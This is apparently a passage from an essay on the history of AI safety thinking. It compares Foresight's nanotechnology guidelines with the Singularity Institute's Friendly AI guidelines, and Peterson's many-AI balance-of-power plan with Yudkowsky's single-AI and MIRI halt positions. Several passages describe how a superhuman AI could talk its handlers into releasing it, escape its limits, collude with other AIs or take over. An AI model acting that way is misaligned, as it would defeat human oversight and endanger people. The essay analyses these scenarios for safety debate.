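The two institutes shared the argument that a powerful technology is foreseeable, that it could do great good or irreversible harm, and that people must work out safeguards before it arrives. Drexler applied this argument to AI as well as nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, he expected machines to do engineering far faster than people, and he described both thinking machines and replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. One of his remedies was to have AI systems keep each other in check.

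Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, made the same argument for AI alone. He thought success and failure could both have unlimited consequences, and that waiting would not help because faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. He also thought people should tackle AI before nanotechnology, since a Friendly AI could do more to help control molecular machines than safe molecular machines could do to control an AI.

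Both institutes rejected Bill Joy's call to give up the most dangerous technologies. The Foresight Institute reasoned that a 99.99% effective ban would leave nanotechnology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Yudkowsky likewise expected a ban on AI to favour whichever states or factions broke it. Foresight still invited Joy to discuss its draft safety rules in May 2000 and adopted his suggestion that developers be required to carry insurance.

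### Two sets of guidelines

Those rules were the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, which began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Peterson was one of twelve listed participants, along with Drexler, Merkle and the computer-security specialist Mark Miller. Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, later revised the text, so no particular clause can be credited to Peterson. When the Foresight Institute publicised the guidelines in June 2000, Jacobstein called them a step towards technologists "exercising social responsibility long in advance" of the technology.

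The Singularity Institute issued its "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" a year later, with *Creating Friendly AI* as the background document. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, discussed several of the recommendations by number in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). The right-hand column below relies on his critique and the background document.

| Question | Foresight's guidelines | Singularity Institute's guidelines |
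|---|---|---|
| What should developers build in? | Dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", control signals from outside, termination dates | A way for the AI to learn its top-level goals and correct them by its programmers' intentions |
| May the system change itself? | Developers should discourage evolution, and any copying error should scramble the blueprint | Yes, and the safeguards must survive the AI rewriting its own code |
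| How can others check compliance? | Audit trails and traceable designs, perhaps with inspections later | Informed people judge the project, because a list of features proves little |
| Who enforces the rules? | Developers at first, with insurance discounts as an incentive and possibly law later | Developers, under informal pressure from people who understand the theory |

Yudkowsky cited Foresight's rules as a contrast to the institute's similarly titled document, not as a model for it. He pointed out that an inspector could easily check whether a replicating device encrypts its blueprint, but not whether programmers had deceived themselves while teaching an AI what is good. He concluded that no law could be both enforceable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI. Foresight said it had modeled its own rules on the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which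 private laboratories followed voluntarily.

Drexler's influence is clearer elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI*. Drexler had proposed dividing the unclaimed resources of space once, equally among everyone alive, so that people with many descendants could not keep claiming more. Yudkowsky imagined each person receiving "a six-billionth share of the Solar System", and in a footnote he credited *Engines of Creation* with raising the problem of unlimited reproduction.

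Hibbard objected that the Singularity Institute's recommendations left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to define those words to suit themselves, and he wanted a public movement and a government agency to stop them. This was a fair criticism of the guidelines as a public standard. Foresight's rules mostly avoid the problem because an engineer needs no theory of the good to test whether a machine runs without its artificial fuel.

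### Limiting a machine or choosing its goals

The analogy between the two technologies fails here. A replicator that needs an artificial vitamin stops when the supply runs out, so its designers don't have to consider its goals. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, added that a machine could receive encrypted instructions by broadcast instead of storing its own. He thought that combining several such safeguards could make a replicator considerably safer than natural bacteria. The remaining danger was that people would deliberately build machines without the safeguards, so he proposed defences modelled on an immune system.

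A superhuman AI might find a way round its limits or talk someone into removing them. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. He summed this up as "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He expected an AI to change itself and outgrow its dependence on people, the features that Foresight most wanted to prevent in a replicator. In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, a notice on Foresight's own website, he said that his design would survive both.

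If he was right, Foresight's methods don't carry over to AI. Peterson came to argue that much of the approach does.

### Peterson's case for many systems

Peterson's talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit was called "Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity", which suggests a concern with survival but not a policy. Three days earlier, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nothing in the speakers' online statements suggested any of them would call for government regulation of AI. His complaint is weak evidence of what Peterson said, since he wrote it before her talk.

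Her position is much clearer in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a 2017 paper with Miller and Allison Duettmann, a colleague at Foresight. The paper starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, which combines people, companies, states and machines and solves problems that no individual could. Civilisation has no single goal, but most of its dealings are voluntary, and people normally enter a voluntary deal only if they expect to gain from it. Over time, and with many failures, this tends to move the world in directions that benefit some people without harming others.

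Replacing that system with one AI would mean choosing the AI's goals, which would require settling moral questions that people have disputed for thousands of years. The technology might well arrive before those questions are settled. Even if the designers succeeded, the result would be what Peterson and colleagues call a "Benevolent Dictator". They borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

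Their alternative is to release many AIs at the same time, serving different people and purposes, so that none can dominate. They model this on the US Constitution, whose framers aimed to prevent tyranny more than to design an ideal government. They call this approach "depessimizing", which means avoiding the worst outcomes and leaving the rest open.

Such a balance fails if one AI can break into all the others, so the plan depends on secure computers. Peterson and colleagues favour capability-based security, in which each program gets only the specific permissions it needs. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and had withstood a full-scale test attack. If the proof is sound, it holds however clever the attacker is, so a superhuman AI can't break seL4's security any more than a person can. This directly answers Yudkowsky's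 doubts about restraining a greater intelligence.

The answer holds only if the proof's assumptions do. One assumption is that the chip matches its design, but the authors think US intelligence has probably required manufacturers to install secret trapdoors. A chip that users could trust would run at least ten times slower, and they say a slowdown of just 3% can put buyers off. They also doubt that an AI could persuade its handlers to release it, but their only argument is that they find such gullibility implausible.

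Peterson and her colleagues hoped secure systems would grow up alongside insecure ones and slowly displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. They thought blockchains might start the process, since thieves quickly destroy any blockchain software with a flaw. Even there, thieves used a known bug to take $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund. Peterson and her colleagues wanted a strategy that would work whether superhuman AI came early or late, but theirs plainly suits a late arrival, because much of the world's software would have to change first.

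Finally, people will need something to trade once machines do every job better, so the paper revives Drexler's proposal for a one-time division of space, with most of each share held in trust and released gradually. *Gaming the Future* (2022), by the same three authors, develops the argument into a general account of voluntary cooperation, with AIs as new participants.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single AI

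In 2001, Yudkowsky had considered a world of many AIs and thought it would not last. He imagined each new superhuman AI running a separate community by its own rules. If attack were easier than defence, the first aggressive AI would destroy everyone without strong enough protection. He compared waiting for such an AI to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence were easier, a cruel AI could torture the inhabitants of its community and nobody outside could rescue them. He therefore expected one AI to act as a kind of operating system for the Solar System, preventing coercion and otherwise leaving people alone.

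In 2004 he proposed that such an AI could work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and act on the wishes that people would then share. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Peterson and colleagues object that designers can't settle what people would really want, and that AI researchers are too narrow a group to speak for everyone.

The best reply is that the proposal is meant to stop the designers from imposing their own answers. Yudkowsky had already written that programmers should not even decide whether there would be one controlling AI. If no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI should discover that and leave several independent civilisations in place. But programmers would still have to choose whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Hibbard (2005) objected in *Critique of the SIAI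 Collective Volition Theory* that if people's extrapolated wishes did not agree, the AI would decline to create a superintelligence, and nothing would stop someone else from building one by other means.

Peterson's side has no complete answer either to the danger that whoever first builds a powerful technology could use it to take over. For nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automated monitors that watch each other and everyone else. They admit that whoever finishes such a system first might attack before others catch up, and they "see no simple answer" to this. They also agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AI is more likely than a gradual rise of many. They argue that anyone able to give the first AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over. This is the weakest step in the argument, because "do not take over" is itself a goal that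 the designers must specify correctly and that must survive the AI's changes to itself.

The two visions are closer than the word "dictator" suggests. The network of watchers would hold "an effective monopoly of force" and use it to keep dealings voluntary, much the same job Yudkowsky gave his single AI. They differ mainly on what happens when the enforcer is wrong. A network of rivals may correct a faulty member, but it may also deadlock or be taken over by a coalition. A single AI could act quickly, but nobody could overrule it.

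Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology is decentralized control feasible* also expresses some doubt about a decentralised future. It describes four possible worlds, of which the one with widespread access to molecular manufacturing and a well-informed public is, "sadly", the least likely.

### MIRI's call for a halt

By 2024, when MIRI adopted its strategy of seeking a worldwide halt, Yudkowsky had dropped his old objection to bans. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large AI training runs. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that developers train modern AIs instead of writing their goals line by line, and can't reliably control what those AIs come to want. It says a superhuman AI made this way would probably pursue aims that have no place for people, and could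 defeat any attempt to stop it. It therefore calls for an international ban, enforced by monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs.

Much of the 2017 criticism does not apply to this position, because MIRI no longer wants anyone to build an AI dictator, even a benevolent one. MIRI's answer to Peterson's plan is also simpler now. If nobody can control the goals of one superhuman AI, releasing many only creates more that nobody controls. They might keep each other in check, but they might also bargain among themselves and leave people out. The US Constitution balances factions that are all human and depend on each other. Shares in the resources of space would protect people only if far more powerful machines respected property rights.

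Peterson's side can apply Foresight's old argument to the ban, since the ban has to work almost everywhere and for a very long time. Peterson and colleagues also warn that top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and an agency strong enough to police the world's computers would be a dangerous concentration of power. MIRI can reply that AI is easier to police than nanotechnology. Jacobstein worried that molecular machines would run on carbon, which anyone can get, whereas training the largest AI models takes specialised chips from a few manufacturers. That advantage shrinks as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

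MIRI is more convincing about danger. The plan for many AIs requires at least some of them to be reliably on people's side, but it includes no explanation of how to achieve that. The case for the plan is more persuasive about power, because a ban and a single benevolent AI both require people to trust an authority that they may be unable to remove.

There is no sign that Peterson has changed her mind since 2022. The Foresight Institute lists her talk "Keeping the Future on Track" at its Vision Weekends in 2024 and 2025, and "Foresight: First 40 Years, Next 40 Years" at the 2026 meeting in Britain. The titles show that she still speaks about steering technology, but not whether she supports a halt.

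### The charge of a single ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat all these people as part of one tradition. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group together transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its movements share people, funders and a dream of utopia through technology. They believe this dream drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, while marginalised people bear much of the harm. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose that engineers can properly test.

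James Hughes, a co-founder of the transhumanist think tank IEET, and Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2023. They compared the charge to a conspiracy theory and argued that it ignores left-wing traditions of thought about the future. Hughes's career supports the point about diversity, since he was Hibbard's "obvious choice" when Hibbard wanted a speaker to argue for AI regulation at the 2006 Summit.

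Peterson's case is good evidence for Gebru and Torres's claim of a shared network. The same people attended the same gatherings, and some donors funded both institutes. In Foresight Institute's *Cyber nano AGI risks computer security effective altruism*, an interviewer remarks that the idealism of a community from Peterson's youth resembles that of effective altruism. Peterson and her colleagues thank Yudkowsky for his comments on the paper in which they criticise him, and they share his belief that superhuman AI will eventually arrive unless civilisation collapses first.

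The evidence for a single ideology is weaker. The 2017 paper does not discuss improving human heredity. The closest it comes is to list, as one reason people oppose continual redistribution, that it "appears to reward high reproductive rates". Peterson and Yudkowsky both expect advanced AI, but they disagreed sharply about who should control it. Peterson and colleagues also speak well of Drexler's proposal to use many AIs restricted to particular problems instead of one general agent. This position is closer to Gebru and Torres's than to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for AI, although Peterson wants restricted systems as a safer route to superhuman AI and Gebru and Torres want them in place of it.
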